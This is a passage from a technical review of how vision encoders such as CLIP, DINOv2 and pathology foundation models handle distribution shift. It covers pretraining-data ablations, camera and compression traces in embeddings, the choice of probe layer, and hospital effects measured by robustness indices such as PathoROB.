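They therefore removed the similar images and retrained. ImageNet served as the yardstick, because models trained on it do badly on sketches. For each test image *t*, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and recorded that similarity:

*s*\*(*t*) = max *s*(*t*, *x*), over all ImageNet training images *x*

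They then deleted every web image whose similarity to *t* exceeded *s*\*(*t*). For example, if ImageNet's closest match to a sketch of a deer had a hypothetical similarity of 0.60, they deleted every web image whose similarity to the sketch was above 0.60. They also added ImageNet's training images to the web data, so that both collections had the same closest match for each test image.

| Training data | Web images removed | ImageNet | Sketch | R |
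|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-duplicated LAION plus ImageNet, 201 million images | none | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without images too similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without images too similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Without images too similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Removing the images most like ImageNet-Sketch from CLIP's pretraining data lowered its accuracy on that set by 5.4 points. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP, would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's advantage over such a model fell from roughly 36 points to about 31, so the removed images explained only a small part of it.

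### Removing a whole style

The deletion rule left many drawings in the pretraining data. For example, it could remove a sketch of a dog that resembled a test image but keep millions of sketches of other things. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried to remove every image in this style in their 2024 follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*.

They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They judged mainly by texture, counting pictures with fine, realistic texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. They trained classifiers on most of these labels and accepted only images classified with enough confidence to be right 98% of the time on held-out examples. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They discarded the remaining images, almost two thirds of the collection, as ambiguous. They also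 removed images of the wrong style from the test sets, since some of the supposed renditions were ordinary photographs.

Then they trained CLIP on different collections of about 57 million images each.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
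| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell to less than half that of the random sample. Replacing under a quarter of the natural images with renditions restored accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point.

The two experiments removed different things, so their measurements are compatible, although the 2024 paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the 2023 one. The 2023 deletions removed the near-copies but left plenty of other drawings for the models to learn from. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the collection by the strict count, or about 12 million images, down from 7.9%. Together, the results suggest that CLIP can recognise a sketch without having seen a near-copy of it, but does much worse if it has seen hardly any drawings.

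Exposure to renditions does not explain all of CLIP's robustness, however. On the photographs of ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the models trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as those trained on ordinary LAION data, so something about web photographs must account for it. They may include more of the odd angles and cluttered rooms found in ObjectNet, which would again be an effect of exposure, or their variety may lead to features that work more generally. Testing these explanations separately would require a classifier for unusual viewpoints, which is harder to define than one for drawings.

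### New combinations of style and object

Another possibility is that CLIP learns styles and objects separately and then combines them. A model trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats might then recognise a sketch of a dog. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding chosen styles to a training set made up mostly of photographs. The training sets were comparable in size, and every model was tested on sketches of the same classes.

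| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other classes that were possible answers in the test | 19.2% |
| Sketches of classes that were not possible answers | 27.1% |
| Four other styles, such as paintings and clip art, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The four styles and sketches of other possible answers | 28.1% |
| The four styles and sketches of classes that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
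| The four styles and sketches including the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on images in a variety of styles improved accuracy even when none of the images were sketches. But adding sketches of only some of the classes the model had to choose from made accuracy worse than adding no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to assume that a sketch always shows one of the classes it has seen as sketches. Their results supported this, because accuracy rose when the added sketches showed only classes that were not among the possible answers, and so could not cause this mistake.

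For one style, very crude doodles, a model also failed almost completely to recognize classes it had seen only in other styles. It scored 1.7% on these classes, compared with 50.7% on classes it had seen as doodles. Its internal features for doodles overlapped less with those for other styles, so what it had learned about the objects from other pictures did not carry over.

Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures and, contrary to Fang and colleagues, found that CLIP was consistently more robust. They suggest richer captions as the reason, citing other research. Captions may therefore have some direct effect, but the classifiers also became more robust as the variety of styles grew, so both studies support the view that the images matter.

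### Distortions that the web does not contain

LAION-C tests existing models on images unlikely to be in any web collection, whereas the studies above train new encoders on chosen images. Li and colleagues applied six artificial distortions to ImageNet photographs, each at five strengths. They tested 58 models, which had to assign each image to one of 16 broad classes, such as "dog" or "boat". In a laboratory, 19 people also completed a total of 11,400 trials, seeing an image for 2.5 seconds in each trial before choosing a class.

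The table gives their comparison of the best person with the best model. It also shows the accuracy of one large CLIP model, pretrained on two billion LAION images, before and after fine-tuning on the distortions.

| Distortion | What it does | CLIP before | CLIP after | Best person against best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Rebuilds the image from small pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% | Similar |
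| Vertical lines | Reduces the image to bent vertical strokes | 51.2% | 93.6% | Similar, people ahead at the highest strength |
| Glitched | Shifts strips of the image and its colours | 69.8% | 96.8% | Similar |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 88.2% | 97.8% | Model far ahead |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with overlapping figures | 64.4% | 89.8% | Model far ahead |
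| Stickers | Pastes pieces of other pictures over it | 24.6% | 67.4% | Model far ahead |

The gains from fine-tuning show that the distorted images still contain enough information to be classified. Li and colleagues also checked that the distortions were unfamiliar, using a standard measure of the distance between two collections of embeddings. LAION-C was about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C, an older test set with blur, noise and simulated weather.

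These results are evidence that web-trained models can cope with some changes they have not seen. But the comparison uses the best of 58 models for each distortion, and a particular model may do far worse. The CLIP model in the table got only a quarter of the sticker images right, although the best model on that distortion far outperformed the best person. The 58 models also differ in size, design and training, so the test cannot isolate the effect of pretraining data.

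More importantly, LAION-C tests artificial changes, such as turning a picture into a mosaic of tiny photographs, which no scanner or wildlife camera does. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes predicts robustness to natural ones weakly at best, so a high score on LAION-C is not a reason to expect good results in a new hospital.

### Image-only encoders on matched data

Fang and colleagues' conclusion implies that an encoder trained without text on the same images as CLIP should be about as robust. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO encoders of the same design on the same 10 million web images, then fitted linear probes.

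| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Car models | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.8% | 53.0% | 74.7% | 52.3% |
| DINO | 66.4% | 53.5% | 54.1% | 43.0% |

Both lost about 13 points on ImageNet-V2. Captions made a large difference only to fine distinctions, such as between car models, which people often name in captions. This agrees with Fang and colleagues, but ImageNet-V2 is a lenient test. Nguyen and colleagues' six data sources also gave indistinguishable results on it, and differed only on drawings and unusual views.

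*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison at a much larger scale, with 2 billion web images and encoders of 1 to 7 billion weights. From 5 billion weights upwards, the image-only encoders matched or beat CLIP on average at answering questions about pictures. Encoders trained in the same way on ImageNet did worse, and making them larger did not help. The experiment did not measure robustness to shift directly, but it shows that a large encoder needs varied images to benefit from its size.

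Developers of image-only encoders must also choose which images to train on. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) criticises the training sets of DINOv2 and DINOv3 because images were chosen for their resemblance to benchmark images, and some benchmark training images were repeated up to 100 times. It argues that encoders trained this way may be fragile on data unlike the benchmarks, and recommends using web images with as little selection as possible. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that this has a drawback, since a broad mixture is usually less robust to a particular shift than the best single source for that shift.

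Training method and network design also affect robustness. Bolya and colleagues improved accuracy on shifted sets by refining the training method without changing the data. *CLIMP* (2026) replaced CLIP's usual transformer with another network design, Mamba, and averaged 35.2% on five ImageNet variants, 2.0 points above the best transformer in its comparison. That gain is small compared with the 22 points that renditions added in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiment.

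### Images that are rare on the web

An encoder's scores on sketches and paintings are weak evidence of how well it will handle images that are rare on the web, such as infrared photographs or microscope slides. The scores partly reflect how many drawings the training data contained, and that data may have contained very few images of these rarer kinds. Finding out whether it included any is more useful.

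A subject and a setting can each be common in pretraining data while their combination is rare. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that CLIP's accuracy on a pair of concepts is strongly correlated with how often the two occur together in its pretraining data, relative to chance. An encoder trained on many pictures of deer and many infrared pictures may still do poorly on infrared pictures of deer. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) reports that encoders with larger-scale pretraining, including DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, do better on new pairings of animal and background. But their pretraining data may already have included similar pairings, so this result doesn't show whether they generalise better or were trained on similar images.

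If an encoder's pretraining data lacks the right kind of image, a modest number of suitable images may help more than many unrelated ones. *SEEC* (2026) pretrained encoders only on photographs of the outer eye. The best of them located the iris and the corners of the eye in images from another dataset more accurately than DINOv2, which had far more training data. The choice of images also matters. If Kempf and colleagues' shortcut carries over to cameras, adding infrared images of boar but not of deer could lead a model to label any animal in infrared a boar.

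It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the largest encoders. Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that their 2024 result should hold at larger scales, because the relative loss on renditions stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million training images. But SigLIP 2 was trained on 10 billion images, about 175 times as many as their largest set, and a much larger encoder might combine styles and objects better than the small ones in these experiments. The researchers also did not control for which objects appear in their natural and rendition sets, so the sets may differ in more than style. Retraining at full size would give stronger evidence, but few groups can afford it. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) avoids the cost of retraining from scratch by using an unlearning technique to make a trained CLIP model forget certain styles, but the model may still retain features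 it learned from them.

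## Probes of frozen encoders: camera traces and the choice of layer

Retraining experiments reveal little about an encoder that a team already uses. A linear probe on the frozen encoder takes less compute, and it can be trained to predict which camera took a picture instead of what the picture shows. If the probe predicts the camera better than chance from the embeddings of new pictures, the encoder has stored information about the camera, called an acquisition trace.

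The camera trace may still have no effect on a task that uses the encoder. Suppose switching to another camera adds a list of numbers *t* to the embedding of a deer photograph. The ranger's linear probe has a list of weights *w* for each species, so the switch adds *w*·*t* to that species' score. If *w*·*t* is the same for every species, their ranking does not change, however large *t* is. Another classifier with different weights could still use *t* to identify the camera.

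A trained probe can therefore learn to ignore a trace, but only with suitable training data, such as photographs of each species from many cameras. A search by cosine similarity has no weights to adjust, so the trace affects every comparison. If a linear classifier fails to identify the camera, the trace may still be present, because a more complex classifier might find it.

### Reading the camera from the embedding

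Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, probed 47 frozen encoders. Of these, 24 were trained with captions (such as CLIP and SigLIP), 11 with ImageNet labels, and 12 on images alone (such as DINOv2).

They began with edits that people make after taking a picture. They saved each ImageNet image with one of six JPEG compression settings, chosen at random, and trained a linear probe to identify the setting. The settings were mild enough that the differences are hard to see. They did the same with three levels of sharpening and three image sizes. Probes on the best caption-trained encoders were more than 80% accurate on all three tasks, although guessing would give 17% for compression and 33% for the other two. Probes on encoders trained on images alone were generally the least accurate.

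Cameras are harder to study because people use different cameras for different subjects. A probe might predict a long lens because the photograph shows a bird. Ramos and colleagues collected FlickrExif, a set of 356,459 Flickr photographs whose files record the camera and its settings. The encoder receives only the pixels. To hide the subject, they covered the central 90% of each image, which reduced ImageNet accuracy almost to chance. They also made sure that no photographer's pictures were in both the training set and the test set.

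With only the border of each image visible, probes of most caption-trained encoders still separated smartphones from other cameras with over 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for SigLIP and most of the other encoders. When Ramos and colleagues covered less of the image, accuracy rose, which suggests that the subject helps to identify the camera. The masked test is therefore better evidence that a trace exists, but it cannot show how large the trace is in an ordinary photograph, because encoders rarely receive mostly blank images.

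The team also measured how often an image's nearest neighbours in the embedding space came from the same type of camera, smartphone or not. In a collection split evenly between the two, an encoder unaffected by camera type would score about 50%.

| Encoder | Trained on | Same camera type, 10 nearest | Same camera type, 50 nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large, 336-pixel images | Captions | 70.1% | 67.6% |
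| SigLIP, base | Captions | 58.6% | 56.1% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | Images alone | 58.0% | 54.3% |
| ConvNeXt, large | Labels | 56.8% | 55.4% |
| DINOv2, large | Images alone | 54.0% | 52.9% |
| ViT, huge | Labels | 52.8% | 52.6% |

These images were not masked, so some of CLIP's 70.1% may come from subjects that people tend to photograph with their phones.

### When a trace changes the answer

A trace can help or harm, depending on how it correlates with the classes. Suppose two photographs have a similarity of 0.60 if they show the same animal and 0.55 if they do not, and a shared compression setting adds 0.10 (invented figures). The ranger's program gives a new photograph of a deer the label of the most similar reference photograph.

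| Reference photographs with the same compression as the new one | Similarity to deer | Similarity to boar | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.65 | Deer |
| None | 0.60 | 0.55 | Deer |
| Only the deer | 0.70 | 0.55 | Deer, by a wider margin |
| Only the boar | 0.60 | 0.65 | Boar |

In the first two rows, compression changes both similarities equally, and the deer stays ahead by 0.05. In the third row, it raises the similarity of the correct answer, and in the fourth, its effect is larger than the difference between the animals.

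Ramos and colleagues tested these four arrangements, and a fifth in which each reference image had a random setting, on ImageNet and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. Accuracy usually fell only slightly when the reference images all had different settings from the test image or had random ones. When only the right class or only the wrong classes shared the test image's setting, accuracy changed considerably for some encoders, most of all for caption-trained ones. Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. In one example the team chose to illustrate this, four of the ten nearest images showed the right class when all settings matched, compared with eight when only the right class shared the test image's setting and two when only the wrong classes did.

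Most robustness tests alter every test image in the same way, as in the second row of the table, so they can miss this weakness. The third and fourth arrangements are extreme. The team had to prepare a separate reference set for each test image, and no real collection is sorted so neatly. A weaker correlation could plausibly arise if most of the ranger's boar photographs came from one model of camera, or if one hospital supplied most of the cancer slides in a pathology collection.

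The team could not change the camera trace after a photograph was taken, so they built a collection called PairCams by photographing 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Both photographs in each pair were taken from the same angle with automatic settings. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find its partner among pictures of other things. Encoders did better when those other pictures came from the partner's type of camera than when they came from the query's own type. Some encoders that were nearly perfect in the first case found fewer than 85% of the partners in the second. Because the subjects were the same, this is stronger evidence of reliance on the camera than the Flickr neighbours are. But a compact camera from 2004 and a phone from 2022 also produce visibly different pictures, so the encoders may have been responding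 only to visible differences.

### Where the traces come from

Ramos and colleagues suggested that caption-trained encoders keep these traces because their developers use little augmentation, the random alteration of training images. DINOv2's training randomly blurs images, changes their colours and turns some grey, which damages the fine pixel patterns that compression and cameras leave. The team tested the idea by training CLIP-style encoders on 15 million captioned images with and without DINOv2's colour augmentations. The augmentations made probes much less accurate at detecting processing and greatly reduced the effect of processing on classification. Their effect on camera traces was smaller and less consistent. SigLIP is an exception to this explanation, since it stores less about compression than other caption-trained encoders without heavy augmentation.

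Weak augmentation explains how a trace can survive training, but not why an encoder would learn to keep it. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that encoders keep traces because the traces help predict the labels or captions. In LAION, for instance, photographs with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land.

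They tested this by assigning each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings. The share of each class's images with that setting varied between versions of the dataset, and the rest had random settings. ResNet-50 networks trained on versions with a stronger correlation between compression and class stored more information about compression, resizing, camera maker and aperture. These networks also recognised fewer of the original test images. When compression was unrelated to class, a probe could identify the setting only slightly better than chance, even though the augmentation was the same.

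In a similar experiment with real camera settings, Stojnić and colleagues trained CLIP-style encoders on three sets of 6.4 million LAION images with different correlations between settings and caption topics. The settings interfered most with recognition when this correlation was strongest. Probes for the settings showed no such clear pattern, so they would have been a poor guide to the interference.

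The team then tried two remedies on a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. The first added blurring, colour changes and conversion to grey during training. The second put a linear layer on top of the finished encoder, trained to make compression hard to detect from the embeddings while keeping them close to the originals. In the table, "interference" is the difference in accuracy between cases where the trace favours the right answer and cases where it favours the wrong one.

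| Remedy | Compression read correctly | Interference from compression | Interference from camera type | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 2.7 points | 3.5 points | 78.2% |
| Augmentation | 30.7% | 1.4 points | 1.6 points | 77.3% |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 0.8 points | 2.3 points | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 0.3 points | 1.6 points | 76.5% |

The two remedies left compression about equally readable, but the added layer reduced its interference more. Each remedy also lowered accuracy by about one point.

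Augmentation is therefore part of the explanation, along with correlations in the training data. Removing the trace may also help with other shifts. With augmentation, the same network gained 3.2 points on ImageNet-R and 3.6 on ImageNet-Sketch. But blurring training images or turning them grey could help a network recognise drawings for reasons unrelated to cameras. The added layer is a better test because it was trained only against compression. It often raised accuracy, mostly for the encoders with the strongest traces, and sometimes lowered it for encoders like DINOv2.

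Traces can also be useful. Networks trained on images whose compression correlated strongly with their class were better at telling generated images from photographs, a task where low-level pixel patterns matter.

### Ordinary edits in CLIP and DINOv2

Even when edits and classes are uncorrelated, a small edit can also move an embedding far enough to change the answer. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this in four CLIP and two DINOv2 encoders, using nine kinds of change, including compression, brightness, blur and simulated frost, at several strengths.

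Their measure, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all versions of an image. Since they scale every embedding to length 1, the radius lies between 0, where the edits change nothing, and 1. For just two versions with cosine similarity *c*, the ball's diameter is the distance between them, which gives

radius = ½√(2 − 2*c*)

A cosine similarity of 0.98 corresponds to a radius of 0.10.

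Which family was more stable depended on the type of image change. On compressed ImageNet images, the average radius was 0.038 for the large DINOv2 and 0.084 for a CLIP encoder of the same size and design, in line with the probing results. Under defocus blur, DINOv2 had the larger radius, 0.146 against 0.108. These comparisons are rough, because the same radius matters more in an encoder whose classes lie close together.

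The changes also affected classification and depth estimation, which predicts how far away each pixel is. The depth model used images of indoor scenes.

| Change to the image | CLIP, zero-shot ImageNet accuracy | DINOv2, linear-probe ImageNet accuracy | DINOv2, depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 86.6% | 0.35 |
| Compression | 65.1% | 84.6% | 0.37 |
| Out-of-focus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% | 0.39 |
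| Simulated frost | 61.4% | 83.6% | 0.47 |
| Blur as through rough glass | 59.0% | 82.9% | 0.38 |

Frost lowered DINOv2's classification accuracy by only 3.0 points but raised its depth error by about a third. An encoder that is stable enough for one task may therefore be too unstable for another. CLIP's losses were larger, but the two classifiers also differ in size and in how they obtain a label, so CLIP is not necessarily the weaker encoder.

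Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew. After fitting a line on labelled images, Liu and colleagues could predict the accuracy on other images from their radius alone. But a small radius alone does not make an encoder good. When they fine-tuned CLIP only to give compressed and uncompressed copies the same embedding, the radius fell to 0.01 and ImageNet accuracy to 0.16%, because the encoder no longer distinguished the classes. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original embeddings kept accuracy at 68.0%, with a radius of 0.06.

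### Real changes of light and camera settings

All nine of these changes are artificial. For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) instead displayed 2,000 photographs on a screen in a dark room and took pictures of the screen with a real camera. They switched the room lights on and off and varied the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 pictures.

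A screen produces its own light, so room lighting affects it less than it affects most objects. For the ImageNet-ES Diverse dataset, Baek, Han and colleagues therefore photographed printed images under six kinds of lighting (*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, 2025). The table compares automatic exposure, the usual camera setting, with a method that takes 27 pictures at different settings and keeps the one on which the model is most confident. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP.

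| Model | Original images | Screen, automatic | Screen, chosen setting | Print, automatic | Print, chosen setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 86.0% | 32.1% | 78.6% | 17.6% | 43.3% |
| OpenCLIP, 87 million weights | 94.3% | 66.1% | 90.9% | 38.8% | 67.6% |
| DINOv2, 90 million | 93.6% | 74.5% | 90.6% | 44.5% | 72.9% |
| OpenCLIP, 632 million | 94.9% | 79.0% | 93.0% | 45.5% | 74.4% |
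| DINOv2, 1.1 billion | 94.7% | 84.3% | 93.1% | 62.8% | 82.9% |

The printed images are much harder to classify than those on the screen. With automatic exposure, even the largest DINOv2 loses 32 points, and the smaller OpenCLIP loses more than half its accuracy. Changing only the camera settings recovers much of the loss. The ranger might therefore gain more from adjusting the cameras than from buying a larger encoder, at least where the subject keeps still. Taking all 27 pictures of a scene took 2.4 seconds, and a passing deer would move too much in that time.

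Some of the loss may happen before the image reaches the encoder. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that a smaller CLIP's accuracy fell from 87.6% on the originals to 49.0% on the screen and 37.7% on the prints. They tried different brightness and colours on the finished pictures, but this did not make up the loss, which they attribute to information the camera never recorded, for instance in areas that are completely dark or white. However, Baek and colleagues' 2025 study has examples of pictures that look clear to people yet that a model often gets wrong, and of dark or washed-out ones that it gets right. If such cases are common, the encoder is also at fault. Measuring people's accuracy on the same pictures would help separate the two causes.

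Results on these pictures also confirm that robustness to artificial changes may not carry over to real ones. When Baek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with two strong kinds of digital augmentation added to basic ones, its accuracy on artificially corrupted images rose from 51.7% to 57.4%, but its accuracy on ImageNet-ES fell from 50.4% to 49.1%. In a separate comparison without digital augmentation of colour or brightness, replacing half the training images with real camera pictures raised ImageNet-ES accuracy from 49.6% to 55.8%.

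### Which layer to read

An encoder processes an image in a series of layers, and a program can use the output of any of them. Stojnić and colleagues found that compression and resizing were already easy to detect after two of ResNet-50's five stages. They were easiest to detect after the third stage and became harder to detect after that, except in the network trained with a strong correlation between compression and class, where detection kept improving. An ordinary network thus discards part of the trace in its later stages. Im and colleagues also found that early layers register camera settings better. They chose among pictures of each print by how closely the encoder's internal values resembled those for ordinary ImageNet images. Accuracy was 67.3% when they compared the first three layers and 18.9% when they compared the last three.

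Most people use the last layer for recognising objects. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, tested this choice on a vision transformer with 86 million weights, pretrained on a large version of ImageNet. They trained linear probes on its activations for 11 datasets. The last layers worked well on datasets similar to the pretraining images. On less similar datasets, accuracy peaked at a middle layer and then fell. After they fine-tuned the encoder on each dataset, the last layers were best. They conclude that late layers specialise in the images they were trained on.

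They also compared places within a layer. Each layer first mixes information between patches of the image and then processes each patch separately. If *x* is the list of 768 numbers for a patch before this second step, the output is

*x* + *W*₂ · *g*(*W*₁ · norm(*x*))

Here norm rescales the numbers, *W*₁ expands them to 3,072, *g* is a non-linear function called the activation, and *W*₂ compresses them back to 768. People usually probe the output of the whole layer. The table gives the best accuracy over all layers for probes at three places within a layer, on CIFAR-10's small photographs and on a noisy version of them. The probes use a special token that the network processes alongside the patches to summarise the image.

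| Test images | norm(*x*) | After the activation | Layer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.20% | 85.30% | 92.07% |
| CIFAR-10 with heavy speckle noise | 59.95% | 63.35% | 59.80% |

Probing after the activation lowers accuracy by nearly 7 points on clean images and raises it by 3.6 on noisy ones. It was the best position for seven of the 11 datasets. Having four times as many inputs does not by itself explain the gain, because a probe placed just before the activation also had 3,072 inputs and reached only 59.90% on the noisy images. Odonnat and colleagues recommend norm(*x*) when the size of the shift is unclear, but it beats the layer output by only about 0.15 points in both rows.

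The evidence for changing layers in practice is thin. It comes from one fairly small model, and the seven datasets on which the activation did better were five artificial corruptions and two sets of drawings, with no new cameras or hospitals. The study also used accuracy after fine-tuning to rank the datasets by size of shift, so a dataset that is simply difficult would count as strongly shifted. The probes were trained on labelled images of the same kind as the test images, including any noise. The results show which layer holds the most usable information about a new kind of image, but a probe trained on clean images and then used on noisy ones might work better on another layer.

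A middle layer may also carry more of the camera trace, if transformers resemble ResNet-50 here. A ranger who trains a probe on a middle layer could gain information about the animals but also make it easier for the probe to learn which camera sees which species. The safest way to choose a layer is to compare several on labelled photographs from cameras that supplied none of the probe's training images.

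## Studies across hospitals and scanners

Producing an image of a tissue slide involves more steps that can alter its appearance than taking a photograph does. Technicians preserve the tissue, slice it into very thin sections and stain them, usually with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A thicker section looks darker, and a new batch of dye can change the shade. The scanner then adds differences in colour, resolution, compression and image processing, as Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues explain in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026).

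These differences are unrelated to the patient's disease, but a classifier can use them as a shortcut if the mix of diagnoses varies between hospitals. Suppose a cancer centre supplies 90 malignant and 10 benign slides, and a screening clinic supplies 10 malignant and 90 benign (invented figures). A classifier that recognised only the hospital would be right on 90% of these slides without having learned anything about cancer. It would have no useful basis for classifying slides from a third hospital.

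Much of the evidence comes from two public collections. Camelyon17 contains lymph node slides from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals, and the task is to find tumour tissue. The linear trend that Miller and colleagues found between accuracy on original and shifted images did not hold on these slides. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is an American archive of many cancer types, and its breast cancer slides alone came from more than 40 sites. Several developers pretrain encoders on TCGA, so the slides used to test an encoder may also be in its pretraining data.

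### Counting neighbours

In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) asked whether ten pathology encoders group images by cancer or by hospital. They took 2,000 tiles, which are small squares cut from slides, from TCGA. The tiles covered five cancer types and five medical centres, in 20 of the 25 possible combinations. For every tile, they found the 50 nearest others by cosine similarity, and then calculated

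robustness index (2025) = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

with both counts added up over all tiles before the division. Above 1, cancer type has more influence than the centre on which tiles lie close together.

Only Virchow2 passed that mark, with a score of 1.2. UNI2-h and Virchow2's predecessor, Virchow, both scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. The newer versions of Virchow and UNI were more robust than the old ones, but Phikon-v2 was less robust than Phikon.

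Even an index of 1 is a low standard, because an encoder that captured neither cancer type nor centre would score about 1. In this dataset, two tiles picked at random share a cancer type about 21% of the time and a centre about 21% of the time.

The centre a tile came from also affected how it was classified. De Jong and colleagues classified each tile by a vote among its nearest neighbours, then checked which centres the neighbours with the wrong cancer type came from. They limited this check to breast and colon cancer, which all five centres had supplied, so by chance about a fifth of these misleading neighbours should have come from the tile's own centre. The share was higher for every encoder. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre as the tile.

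A trained classifier could learn to ignore the centre, just as the ranger's probe could ignore a camera trace. But a logistic regression, a type of linear probe, was wrong more often on the tiles that the neighbour vote got wrong because of the centre. This suggests that the centre also affects trained classifiers but does not prove it, because some tiles may be hard for any classifier. For every encoder, the same kind of probe identified the centre more accurately than the cancer type. With Virchow2, its accuracy was 95.7% for the centre and 78.6% for the cancer type.

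### PathoROB and the revised index

De Jong then joined a larger group, led by Jonah Kömen, that built a public benchmark called PathoROB and published it in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. Its four datasets contain about 100,000 tiles from 34 medical centres and cover 28 biological classes. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, reports that probes on 20 encoders identified the hospital with 88 to 98% accuracy, and that every encoder had some weakness. In a two-dimensional map of the Camelyon embeddings, Phikon-v2's tiles separate first by hospital, while Virchow2's separate first into tumour and normal tissue, and then by hospital within each.

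PathoROB uses a new version of the robustness index. It leaves out neighbours that match the tile in both respects or in neither, since their closeness could have either cause. It also leaves out tiles from the same slide. Two kinds of neighbour remain:

- SO: the same biological class, from another hospital
- OS: another biological class, from the same hospital

The formula, again with counts added up over all tiles, is

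robustness index (PathoROB) = SO / (SO + OS)

The index runs from 0, where the hospital determines which tiles are close, to 1, where biology does. At 0.5, the two have equal influence. The table shows how to calculate both indices for one tumour tile from hospital A, using invented neighbours from two encoders.

| Ten nearest neighbours | Encoder 1 | Encoder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 6 | 2 |
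| Tumour, another hospital (SO) | 3 | 6 |
| Normal, hospital A (OS) | 1 | 2 |
| Normal, another hospital | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 index | 9/7 = 1.29 | 8/4 = 2.00 |
| PathoROB index | 3/4 = 0.75 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

Encoder 1 has more neighbours that share both the class and the hospital. These neighbours count in both the numerator and the denominator of the 2025 ratio, which pulls it towards 1, but they do not affect the new index.

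Published scores are easy to misread because both versions have the same name. For example, UNI scores 0.88 both on the 2025 scale, where this means that the hospital dominates, and on one of PathoROB's datasets, where it means that biology is well ahead.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) calculated the PathoROB index for 20 pathology encoders in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*. The table below shows some of their results, with DINOv2, which was trained on everyday images, for comparison. The second column shows how often a vote among neighbours correctly identified the hospital on Camelyon, where guessing between the two hospitals would give 50%.

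| Encoder | Hospital identified, Camelyon | Index, Camelyon | Index, TCGA | Index, oesophagus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 92.7% | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Virchow2 | 95.7% | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| CONCH | 95.4% | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Midnight-12k | 97.7% | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| UNI | 99.9% | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Phikon-v2 | 99.9% | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Hibou-L | 100.0% | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
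| DINOv2, base | 91.2% | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

An encoder's index varies greatly between datasets, so it is meaningful only when the dataset is named. Camelyon is by far the hardest dataset for most encoders, and its two hospitals are easy to tell apart by eye because the tiles from Utrecht are much more purple than those from Nijmegen.

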